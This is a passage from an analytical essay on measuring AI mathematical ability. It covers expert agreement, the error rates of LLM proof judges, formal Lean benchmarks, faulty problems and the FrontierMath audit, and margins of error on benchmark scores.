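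The judge's mark is arguably closer to the written rules. The rubric that the experts were supposed to follow lets a proof use standard graduate-level theorems, but Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the experts often took off marks for advanced theorems anyway. A teacher would probably do the same. Some of the differences between experts and judges are therefore about which methods are allowed rather than whether the proof is valid.

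### How far experts agree with one another

*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, had several people grade answers to the same 18 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades to compare. On a scale from 0 to 3, the two grades were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and at most one point apart in 89.6%. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

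kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The graders' kappa was 0.40, which implies that graders marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 27% of the time. The actual graders' agreement was 40% of the way from that chance level to 100%.

The people in this check agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%. Two people answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would agree half the time. The benchmark's usual graders know their own questions better, so their agreement is probably higher.

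A detailed marking scheme helps. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%. The paper cites an agreement rate of about 90% for plain right-or-wrong marking in competitions.

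The graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs that people marked right or wrong, flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. But two graders can both be sure and still disagree, so this figure is only weak evidence of how often a second grader would have given a different verdict.

Human grades aren't always independent of language models. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts could look at an AI-generated judgment before choosing a mark, and they discussed any marks that differed by more than a point. Kong and colleagues also showed their experts AI assessments, but told them not to trust these by default. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested whether AI help affects grading. Partway through the project, its graders began to see proof summaries written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and their agreement with o4-mini's own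 verdicts did not change significantly. This suggests that the summaries did not sway graders much, but a suggested verdict could have a stronger influence.

Disagreement between experts makes a single mark on a proof less reliable. It matters less for an average over hundreds of proofs, because random differences mostly cancel out. A consistently strict or lenient group of experts would still shift the average.

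### LLM judges on university proofs

After the experts finished, Gonzalez and colleagues had seven language models grade the same proofs. Each model received a rubric written for the problem and had to give one of the six marks. It then explained the mark in a separate step.

The model judges passed between 72.2% (DeepSeek-V3) and 90.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro, whose marks correlated best with the experts', passed 74.1%. A pass rate can be close to the experts' even if the judge passes many incorrect proofs.

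Gonzalez and colleagues therefore report two error rates. The leniency rate is the share of expert-failed proofs that the judge passed, and the harshness rate is the share of expert-passed proofs that the judge failed. We can check these definitions with DeepSeek-V3, whose rates as a judge were 39.6% and 12.3%. At those rates, it would pass 87.7% of the 67.7% of proofs that the experts passed, plus 39.6% of the 32.3% that they failed. The total is 59.4 + 12.8 = 72.2%, which matches its published pass rate.

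GPT-5.2 Pro had a leniency rate of 38.0%. Out of every 1,000 proofs, the experts failed 323, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 123 of those. It passed 741 in total, so about one in six of its passes went to a proof that the experts had failed. The last column of the table gives this share for three judges. That column and the harshness rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama are calculated from the other published figures.

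| Judge | Pass rate | Leniency rate | Harshness rate | Share of passes that experts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 26.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 has the pass rate closest to the experts', but only because the number of proofs it wrongly passes is closer to the number it wrongly fails. It makes more errors of both kinds than GPT-5.2 Pro does.

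The one-in-six figure applies to this mixture of strong and weak solvers. If GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates were the same for every solver, about 6% of the proofs it passed would be unsound for a model as good as Gemini 3.0 Pro, and nearly half for a model that wrote only 30% sound proofs. These error rates would also shrink the gaps between models, by the same arithmetic as for final answers, so Gemini 3.0 Pro's lead of 9.6 points over GPT-5 Pro would be measured as about 5.

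GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts on about 82% of pass-or-fail decisions. For comparison, two human graders may agree only about 90% of the time. But the judge wrongly passed about two proofs for every one it wrongly failed, so its errors don't cancel out as random disagreements between experts would. It may also pass somewhat more than 38.0% of flawed proofs, because that figure includes some "proofs" that were only error messages from a model that had timed out, which are easy to fail.

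Even so, GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of these error messages 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for including the problem statement and its formatting. It also gave 0.25 to a correct proof of an unrelated theorem. These marks don't affect pass rates, but they raise average scores.

Judges also tended to accept the premise of a question. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models gave proofs that relied on the false claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, in which every ideal can be generated by a single element. The ideal generated by x and y is a standard counterexample. Experts gave these proofs low marks or zero, but nearly every judge gave them 0.9.

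Some judges were slightly influenced by appearance. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. Notation density accounts for only about 3% of the variation in their marks, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Judges hardly favoured models from their own company, with the largest effect being 0.03 of a mark, for Gemini.

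### Differences by subject and the effect of the rubric

The judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where Llama's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks about 0.15 below the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts allowed proofs to omit routine steps in standard integrals, while the judges deducted marks for the omissions.

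The result for combinatorics matters more because the solvers also made the most mistakes there, so a lenient judge hides their greatest weakness. The complex analysis result may rest on very few problems, since only six of the 214 problems checked for online solutions were in that subject.

*GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory proofs up to graduate level, also compared an LLM judge with human experts. Agreement was moderate to substantial, but on one topic the experts attributed the errors to invented facts, while the judge attributed them to a wrong method. The paper suggests that the judge may miss subtle mistakes in definitions when a proof is long.

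Gonzalez and colleagues tried to improve the judges with a second rubric. The expert rubric allowed standard graduate theorems, while the course-specific rubric penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both, and the experts revised them. The change made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro's grading. Its correlation with the experts' marks went from 0.69 to 0.67, and its leniency rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%. Its harshness rate rose to 11.0%, and about one in six of its passes was still wrong.

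The paper concludes that a judge's grading habits largely override its instructions, but the comparison can't fully support this. The experts graded only with the expert rubric, so even if a judge had followed the course-specific rubric perfectly, its grades would have moved away from theirs wherever the two rubrics differ. The judges did become a little stricter, as instructed. Experts would have to regrade the proofs with the course-specific rubric to determine whether the judges became stricter where that rubric requires it.

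### A benchmark that relies on an automatic grader

Kong and colleagues took the 245 problems in AdvancedMathBench from university examinations, textbooks and a Chinese student contest. They wanted to test many models, with four attempts at each problem. Each model would therefore produce 980 proofs, far too many for experts to grade for every model.

They chose problems by what they call verifier uncertainty. Several models wrote proofs for each candidate problem, and a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, graded each proof several times. If the grader accepts a proof in a fraction q of its attempts, its uncertainty is the entropy

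H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

The inconsistency of a grader's verdicts on a proof is 0 when the grader always gives the same verdict and reaches its maximum of 1 when it accepts the proof half the time. Kong and colleagues dropped problems whose proofs the grader consistently accepted, since those problems were probably easy. They kept proofs that the grader sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected, and experts then reviewed what remained.

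This process also produced 888 proofs for testing judges. For each one, experts recorded the first fatal error (one that breaks the argument) and any earlier errors that a small correction would fix. The main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so a judge that accepts every proof scores zero.

| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 with reasons checked |
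|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Kong and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the best score is 65.1. In that column, a judge gets full credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it finds the errors that the experts found. This is the right measure for a tutor or a referee, who has to explain what is wrong. A benchmark score depends only on the verdict, and the best result for verdicts alone is 76.0. These proofs are also harder to grade than ordinary ones, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a grader's judgements were split.

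Being good at writing proofs doesn't guarantee being good at grading them. On 31 qualifying-examination problems that appear in both tests, models' scores for writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with their balanced F1 for grading, but 0.78 with their ability to reject flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 is good at rejecting flawed proofs but too strict with sound ones. In the full test, it rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them for trivial reasons, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation.

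Kong and colleagues found in their own tests that automatic graders are weak, so they trained a specialised grader for their benchmark. They collected about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs, or roughly eight per problem. Most of these proofs were flawed, so they added about 1,200 sound ones by having models repair errors according to the experts' suggestions. They then trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when both its verdict and its criticisms matched the experts'. The trained grader reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time.

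On 94 proofs held out of training, this grader reached a balanced F1 of 82.1, up from 61.5 before training. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6. The repaired proofs helped the most, raising the score from 66.4 to 79.1.

Reading each proof eight times added only 3 points. The grader accepted 81.4% of sound proofs in one reading and 79.4% in all eight, so it usually repeats its verdict on a sound proof. If the readings were independent, it would have accepted only about 19% in all eight. The extra readings helped more with flawed proofs, raising the share rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, so they caught about a third of the flawed proofs that a single reading missed.

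The answer is reasonable for this benchmark, because the grader only has to mark proofs of 245 known problems, and it is helped by reference solutions and by training on other proofs of the same problems. For the same reason, its score of 82.1 doesn't measure how well it would grade proofs of new problems, or proofs by a future model that uses unfamiliar methods. The score is also based on only 94 proofs. If about half of them are sound, its margin of error is roughly 8 points either way.

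The benchmark's main results, such as GPT-5.5's 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the qualifying-examination problems, therefore need some caution. In the held-out test, the grader accepted 79.4% of sound proofs and rejected 85.0% of flawed ones. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark, a model that made no mistakes would score 79.4, and GPT-5.5's 64.5 would mean that about 77% of its undergraduate proofs were sound. The grader's error rates on the whole benchmark are probably lower, because most proofs are easier to grade than those in the test, but 64.5 may still be several points too low.

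Kong and colleagues' standard is also stricter than that of QEDBench, which passes a proof with one small oversight. They count a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors, not even repairable ones such as a slip in notation. Pass rates on the two benchmarks would therefore differ even if the same experts graded the same proofs.

### Whether newer judges do better

Newer OpenAI models are better judges of Kong and colleagues' proofs. GPT-5.2 accepted 35.0% of the flawed proofs and GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7%. But a model that is better at writing proofs isn't necessarily better at grading them. Claude Opus 4.8, a recent model that writes better proofs than GPT-5.2, accepted 62.1% of the flawed ones.

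*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 as graders on 90 proofs that people had graded from 0 to 7. Gemini 3.1 matched the human grades better on every measure. Gemini 2.5's marks were 0.34 points higher on average, or about 5% of the scale, because it gave partial credit for work to which Gemini 3.1 gave no credit. A change of judge could therefore make a new model appear to gain or lose several percentage points, so the study used the same judges for every model.

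Combining grades can help more than changing models. Single grades from Nemotron, an Nvidia model, had a correlation of 0.56 with the human grades. Averaging five grades raised the correlation to 0.73, and combining different judges raised it above 0.8.

Ospanov and colleagues set a harder test by inserting errors into correct olympiad solutions, which should then lose a set number of points under the marking scheme. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The two human experts scored 0.76. With a reference solution and the marking scheme, every model they tested with standard methods scored below 0.70. Without either, the best model scored 0.53, because it also had to work out how to solve the problem.

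Their own method has the judge write a justification for each mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair these are, making more attempts at the marks that look most promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66. The best judges' agreement is therefore not far below the second expert's, and 48 proofs are too few to measure the remaining gap precisely.

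Simpler grading decisions are easier to automate. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* used 1,000 graded olympiad proofs and found that pass-or-fail marking with a reference solution doesn't require a strong model. Automation may also work for early undergraduate homework. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) report that their system's feedback on such homework was about as good as that of human experts, though it had significant gaps on more advanced questions.

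Kong and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's stronger successors to GPT-5.5, so today's best judges may do better than any in the table. But Dekoninck and colleagues still don't use an LLM judge to grade proofs on MathArena, although they use one to check final answers there. They think such judges may be biased on research-level proofs, and ask for formal proofs instead.

### Formal proofs

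A program checks every step of a Lean proof, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. FormalProofBench, by Ravi and colleagues, has 200 problems to be proved in Lean, including 56 in real analysis and 34 in probability.

The model has up to 40 turns to search Lean's mathematical library, run code and read the error messages before it must submit a proof. Ravi and colleagues reject any proof that adds an axiom, since a model could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, solving 67 problems (33.5%) at an average of $1.34 and 67 minutes per problem. Gemini 3 Pro was second with 18.5%.

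People still have to compare the Lean statement with the English one, and a sample problem from FormalProofBench shows what they have to look for. The English version describes a function that assigns sizes to sets and is never negative. The size of a union of finitely many disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes, and the sizes shrink to zero along any decreasing sequence of sets with no element common to all of them. The task is to prove that sizes also add up this way for an infinite sequence of disjoint sets.

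The Lean version omits the condition that the function is non-negative. The theorem is still true without it, but the task is a little harder, because the model also has to show that an infinite sum of positive and negative terms doesn't depend on their order. In another problem, a missing condition could make the statement false, and so impossible to prove, or make the task trivial. Ravi and colleagues therefore had at least one other person review every statement.

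With formal checking, people have to judge the statement of a theorem instead of its proof. The statement is much shorter and needs checking only once for all models, but even experts don't always agree on what it says. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of formal proofs in theoretical computer science, experts independently checked one another's work and agreed in 90% of cases on the English statements of theorems and in 93% on the formal proofs.

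ArXivLean, the Lean part of MathArena, applies the same idea to new research. One problem is to prove that infinitely many different arrangements of 840 equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 12 dimensions without overlapping. For the September 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra translated results from research papers into Lean. A team member with Lean experience compared the translations with the papers and kept only statements that someone could reasonably prove in Lean. Without that selection, models would score near zero. The 53 remaining problems therefore favour areas that Lean's library already covers.

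Scores on these benchmarks also depend on skill in Lean. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol on ArXivLean but not on MathArena's other benchmarks, and Dekoninck and colleagues suggest this is because Opus is better at programming. Its lead was only six problems, which isn't strong evidence on its own. On FormalProofBench, GPT-5 Nano scored 12.5% and the larger GPT-5 Mini 7.0%, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8.0% without extended reasoning and 3.0% with it. Mathematical ability alone seems unlikely to explain either result. Ravi and colleagues found that weaker runs often got stuck searching the library for lemmas that don't exist, while stronger models began running code early.

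The format of a proof can greatly affect a model's score. Experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's written proofs in QEDBench, but the model solved only 18.5% of FormalProofBench, which requires proofs in Lean. Both benchmarks draw on graduate textbooks and qualifying examinations, so much of the gap probably comes from having to use Lean. Some of it may come from the FormalProofBench problems, which Ravi and colleagues chose to challenge the models of late 2025.

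This is one reason Gonzalez and colleagues decided against using Lean for QEDBench. Their other reason was that a model translating a problem into Lean may prove a weaker statement than the original. That objection doesn't apply when the benchmark supplies the Lean statement, as FormalProofBench and ArXivLean do.

Formal checking is also a poor fit for some coursework. Gohr and colleagues point out that in some undergraduate exercises, a large part of the work is turning a description in words into a precise mathematical question, and a proof assistant can't check that step. It also doesn't assess whether a valid proof is clear, and it gives no partial credit. A solution that QEDBench's experts would mark at 0.9 for one unexplained step gets nothing in Lean until the model fills the gap.

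## How many of the problems are themselves faulty?

If a problem is faulty, an expert, an LLM judge or a proof checker can follow the rules exactly and still reject a good solution. Estimates of how many problems are faulty range from about 1% to more than 40%, depending on the benchmark and how thoroughly auditors checked it.

### Kinds of fault

Ballon and colleagues cleaned Omni-MATH before using it to compare two judges, and their public corrections are a useful record of faults a benchmark can contain. A mathematician read all 4,428 olympiad problems twice, and the team edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for marking against a stored answer.

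The most common reason for a tag, with 115 cases, was that a proof task had been stored with a short answer. In one such task, h is a smooth function of x and y, and ρ = y ∂h/∂x − x ∂h/∂y. The solver must prove or disprove that, whenever d > r > 0, the integral of ρ is zero over some disc of radius r whose centre is at distance d from the origin.

GPT-5 answered "True" and proved it by moving a disc once around the origin and tracking the integral of h over the disc. This integral changes at a rate equal to the integral of ρ over the disc. After a full turn, the integral of h returns to its starting value, so its rate of change can't have been always positive or always negative and must have been zero somewhere. But Omni-Judge rejected "True" because it did not match the stored answer, "Proven: such a circle S exists".

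Another 61 problems originally came with a picture, but most no longer have it. One asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3. GPT-5's response was a request for the figure, which Omni-Judge marked wrong because the stored answer is 23. GPT-5 reported missing information in 28 of the 61 cases, and GPT-5 mini, the better of the two judges, marked all 28 responses wrong, so the scoring doesn't reward a model for reporting that a problem can't be solved.

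Another 54 problems ask for an estimate, for which the original contest gave partial credit. One of GPT-5's estimates should have earned 18.44 of 20 points, but it got none because it did not equal the exact value.

Wrong and incomplete reference answers are harder to find, because someone has to solve the problem to notice them. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 correctly answered that the pairs are the solutions of m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). There are infinitely many, because any solution (m, n) gives another, (5m − n, m), so (2, 1) leads to (9, 2) and then to (43, 9). GPT-5 mini rejected this answer because its instructions were to treat the reference answer as correct.

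A problem can also lack an assumption or a definition. Some Omni-MATH entries contained only part b or c of a question, without the background in part a. U-MATH's particle problem has two defensible answers because its convention about time is unstated.

Neither of the paper's two main figures measures how many Omni-MATH problems are faulty. The 647 edits (14.6% of the problems) include formatting repairs that leave the mathematics unchanged, but Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers systematically. They found the incomplete list of pairs only because it was among the 100 judge disagreements they examined. Eleven of those disagreements involved a wrong or incomplete reference answer, and three involved an ill-posed problem.

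The sample with 14 faults came from the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. A faulty problem is more likely than a sound one to cause a disagreement, so the sample's 14% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If 14% of all 338 involved a fault, that would be about 47 problems, or 1.1% of the 4,181 in the cleaned set. The full number is probably higher, because when a reference answer is plainly wrong and the model is right, both judges will usually reject the model's answer, and the problem never gets into the sample.

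### FrontierMath before the audit

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required every problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check exactly, such as a large integer or a matrix. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics had to be below 1%. In the current setup, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens. It submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

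These rules prevent lucky guesses, but they also mean that a small mistake by the author can invalidate a problem. If the author drops a factor of 2 near the end of a long calculation, the stored answer will be wrong and the grader will reject every correct answer, even if the rest of the author's solution is right.

Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the statement and mistakes in the answer key or the checking program. By then Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

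In early 2025, the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* had already pointed out that the first public sample problem, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, made no sense as written. The essay's author noticed this within five minutes, but the problem had been public for four months and apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author confirmed that one formula was nonsense, and Epoch AI fixed it. The private problems had far fewer readers, so similar errors in them could more easily go unnoticed.

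### What the audit found

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It believed that most of the flags were right but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
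| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 42.7% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

At the early rate of 1 in 20, about 18 of 350 problems would be faulty, but the audit found 147. If both figures count the same kind of error, the second reviewers in 2024 caught only about one fault in eight. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI kept adding problems after 2024. Still, reviewers can count only the errors they notice. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a reviewer may well check the author's solution instead of working out a new one, and can then easily overlook the same error the author did.

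Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors". The changelog lists the number of corrections and removals but does not sort them by type. Outsiders can't sort them either, because all but twelve of the problems are private. We therefore don't know how many of the 147 had a wrong answer and how many had an unclear statement.

### The highest score a perfect model can get

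Suppose a share e of the problems is faulty. Let s be a model's accuracy on the sound problems, and m the share of faulty problems on which its answer happens to match the stored one. Its score is

score = s × (1 − e) + m × e.

A perfect solver has s = 1. If the stored answers to the faulty problems are wrong, it will not match them, so m = 0 and its score is 1 − e. It would therefore have scored 62% on Tier 4, where 19 of the 50 problems were faulty, and about 57% on Tiers 1 to 3.

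These ceilings are approximate, because some faulty problems keep the same answer when their wording is corrected, and a good solver can still earn the point for them. The Artin problem's author had heard that models' approaches gave roughly the right answer, as though they had understood what the formula was meant to be.

Faults distort scores more as models improve. The table compares UGMathBench's estimated fault rate of 2.7% with Tier 4's 38%, assuming that m is zero.

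| Accuracy on sound problems | Score with 2.7% faulty | Failures due to faults | Score with 38% faulty | Failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.5% | 3% | 12.4% | 43% |
| 60% | 58.4% | 6% | 37.2% | 61% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 22% | 55.8% | 86% |
| 99% | 96.3% | 74% | 61.4% | 98% |

If 2.7% of problems are faulty, a weak model loses half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. But for a model that solves 99% of the sound problems, the faulty ones account for about three quarters of its failures. The small effect on weak models also helps explain why FrontierMath's errors went unnoticed. In November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of its problems, and the mathematics was hard enough to explain the low scores.

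By October 2025 the faults were affecting Epoch AI's conclusions. Models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (57%) at least once. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would not raise this above 70%. It assumed that 10% of the problems would stay unsolved because of errors, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. With a fault rate of nearly 43%, errors could account for all of the 30% that it expected to stay unsolved.

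Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3. This score may also understate the share of valid problems that the model solved. If all its correct answers were on problems that version 2 left unchanged, it solved about 87% of those. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because some of its correct answers may have been on problems that Epoch AI later corrected.

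### How the scores changed

According to Epoch AI, all scores are higher on version 2 and the ranking of models is similar. We would expect this if the faults affected all models about equally, because they would then multiply every score by roughly the same 1 − e. Gaps between models shrink by the same factor, so a lead of 10 points on the sound Tier 4 problems would have appeared as 6.2 points in version 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 2 at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

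*FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35.4% to 72.5% and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. These figures are often quoted, but Digital Applied took them from secondary sources, and Epoch AI's June announcement does not include them.

The corrections alone probably can't explain a rise that large. Epoch AI scores models on the private problems, and Tier 4 had 48 of these in version 1 and has 41 in version 2. GPT-5.5's original score of 35.4% is 17 out of 48. Even if all 17 correct answers still counted and it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 out of 41, or 70.7%. More realistically, it would do as well on the corrected problems as on the 29 unchanged ones, of which it solved at most 17, so its new score would be at most about 59%. The rest of the reported rise would have to come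 from something else, such as a luckier run or different test settings.

The same calculation predicts a score of about 79% after the audit for Google's AI co-mathematician. Digital Applied lists it at 48% before the audit and 75.6% after, so the corrections could explain the whole rise.

Fable 5's scores are also high enough to limit how many wrong reference answers can remain. A model will rarely match a wrong answer that is nearly impossible to guess, so most of the problems it gets right must have correct reference answers. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, so no more than about 5 of the 41 private problems can still have a wrong reference answer.

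### When a model matches a wrong answer

Sometimes a model reproduces a wrong reference answer. On a multiple-choice test this may be luck, but luck is very unlikely when the answer is a large integer. The model may have seen the answer key, or it may have made the same mistake as the author. A shared mistake is more likely if the model's working contains a recognisable error that leads to the reference answer. If the working leads to a different number but the model gives the reference answer anyway, it has probably memorised it.

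FrontierMath would suit this test because version 2 replaced many old answers and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has the solutions to most of the problems. Epoch AI has published a less specific test, which compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the rest. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second, the opposite of what copying would produce. Neither difference is statistically significant.

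One Omni-MATH item is an accidental test of the same kind. It asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement at a November 2023 contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 answered correctly. Ballon and colleagues see this as a sign that the contest may have been in GPT-5's training data. The model could also have guessed correctly, because the answer is likely to be fairly small.

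A problem's writer and the models could make the same mistake, even in research mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* mentions a contributor who thinks models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to try to prove it when he met the problem in his own research, and he found that the truth was more subtle. If he had made the same assumption, the reference answer would have been wrong, and the models that now fail would have received full credit.

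### Using models to find the faults

Audits of other benchmarks have also found wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found 69 disputed questions and concluded that the stored answer to 63 of them was wrong. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

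The 63 wrong answers are 1.2% of the 5,406 questions tested. This is a minimum, because a search based on agreement between models misses any question on which the models agree with a wrong stored answer. The search was still very efficient, since people had to judge only 69 questions, and more than nine in ten of those were faulty.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many disciplines, needed much more work. Its auditors passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed the other 689 as uncertain. After the revision, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions that had a faulty problem or answer. Together, these gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had such a fault, if scores on the others hardly changed.

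The best figure for the university-level sets is still Xu and colleagues' estimate of 2.7% for UGMathBench. They looked only at the problems o1-mini failed, so the estimate leaves out faults in problems where its answer was marked correct. FrontierMath's 42% is a poor guide to these sets, because students soon complain about wrong answers in a homework system.

Audits that start from models' failures are biased, because they mostly find faults that lowered models' scores. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and 10 of a benchmark's 100 reference answers are wrong. Each model correctly solves six of those 10 problems, but only two of the six are the same for both. If an audit corrects only the reference answers to the six problems that A solved, A gains 6 points and B gains 2. A now leads by 4 points, although a complete audit would have given both models 6 more points. Ambiguous problems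 carry a similar risk, since an auditor may adopt the model's reading.

This bias could have affected FrontierMath, but the evidence for a large effect is weak. The similar rankings suggest that the corrections did not greatly favour one company's models, though an advantage of a few points could leave most of the ranking unchanged. The final total also exceeded the third of problems flagged by May, so the audit did more than confirm the first flags. Neither the May notice nor the June announcement names the models that flagged problems, so it is hard to check whether those models' own scores rose unusually much.

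People still have to check the problems that models flag as faulty, because a model can confidently reject a sound problem. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader described giving Gemini a Hungarian competition problem about whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once, with jump lengths that also include every positive integer exactly once. Gemini declared the problem unsolvable and the official answer wrong, and did not change its answer when the reader showed it the human solution. Another comment identified the error, which was Gemini's false and unproved assumption that the density of the visited numbers must approach 1.

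Checking the flags does not find faults that no model flagged. To estimate how many there are, auditors would also need to take a random sample of unflagged problems and have experts solve them without seeing the stored answers or the models' answers. This would be expensive for FrontierMath, but a lecturer could do it for a few dozen calculus problems in an afternoon. Epoch AI has begun to review other organisations' benchmarks as well, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*.

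## When is a gap between two models more than chance?

Even if every problem is sound and every answer is marked correctly, a score depends partly on luck. It depends on which problems happen to be in the set, since a few more integrals of a certain type might suit one model better than another. It can also change from run to run, because most models choose each token partly at random and can solve a problem once and fail it the next time.

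### The margin of error of one score

If a model attempts n independent problems once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically lies from the model's true accuracy, which is its average over all problems of the same kind. For a single run, the formula covers both kinds of luck. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score should contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asked developers to report the standard error with every score, as researchers in other sciences do.

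The margin of error can be large on a small set. On the 41 private problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model that solves 31 scores 76%. Its standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24/41), or 6.7 points, which gives a margin of 13 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 63% to 89%.

The margin of error is much smaller on U-MATH's 900 text problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 838 (93.1%) and o3-mini solved 835 (92.8%), a gap of three problems, and each score has a margin of about 1.7 points.

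These calculations idealise the problems as a random draw from an endless supply. Chernyshev and colleagues picked the hardest problems they could find for U-MATH, and Tier 4 wasn't a random draw either. The margin is a rough estimate of how much a score might change on another set built in the same way. It doesn't cover marking errors or faulty problems, whose effect doesn't shrink as a benchmark grows.

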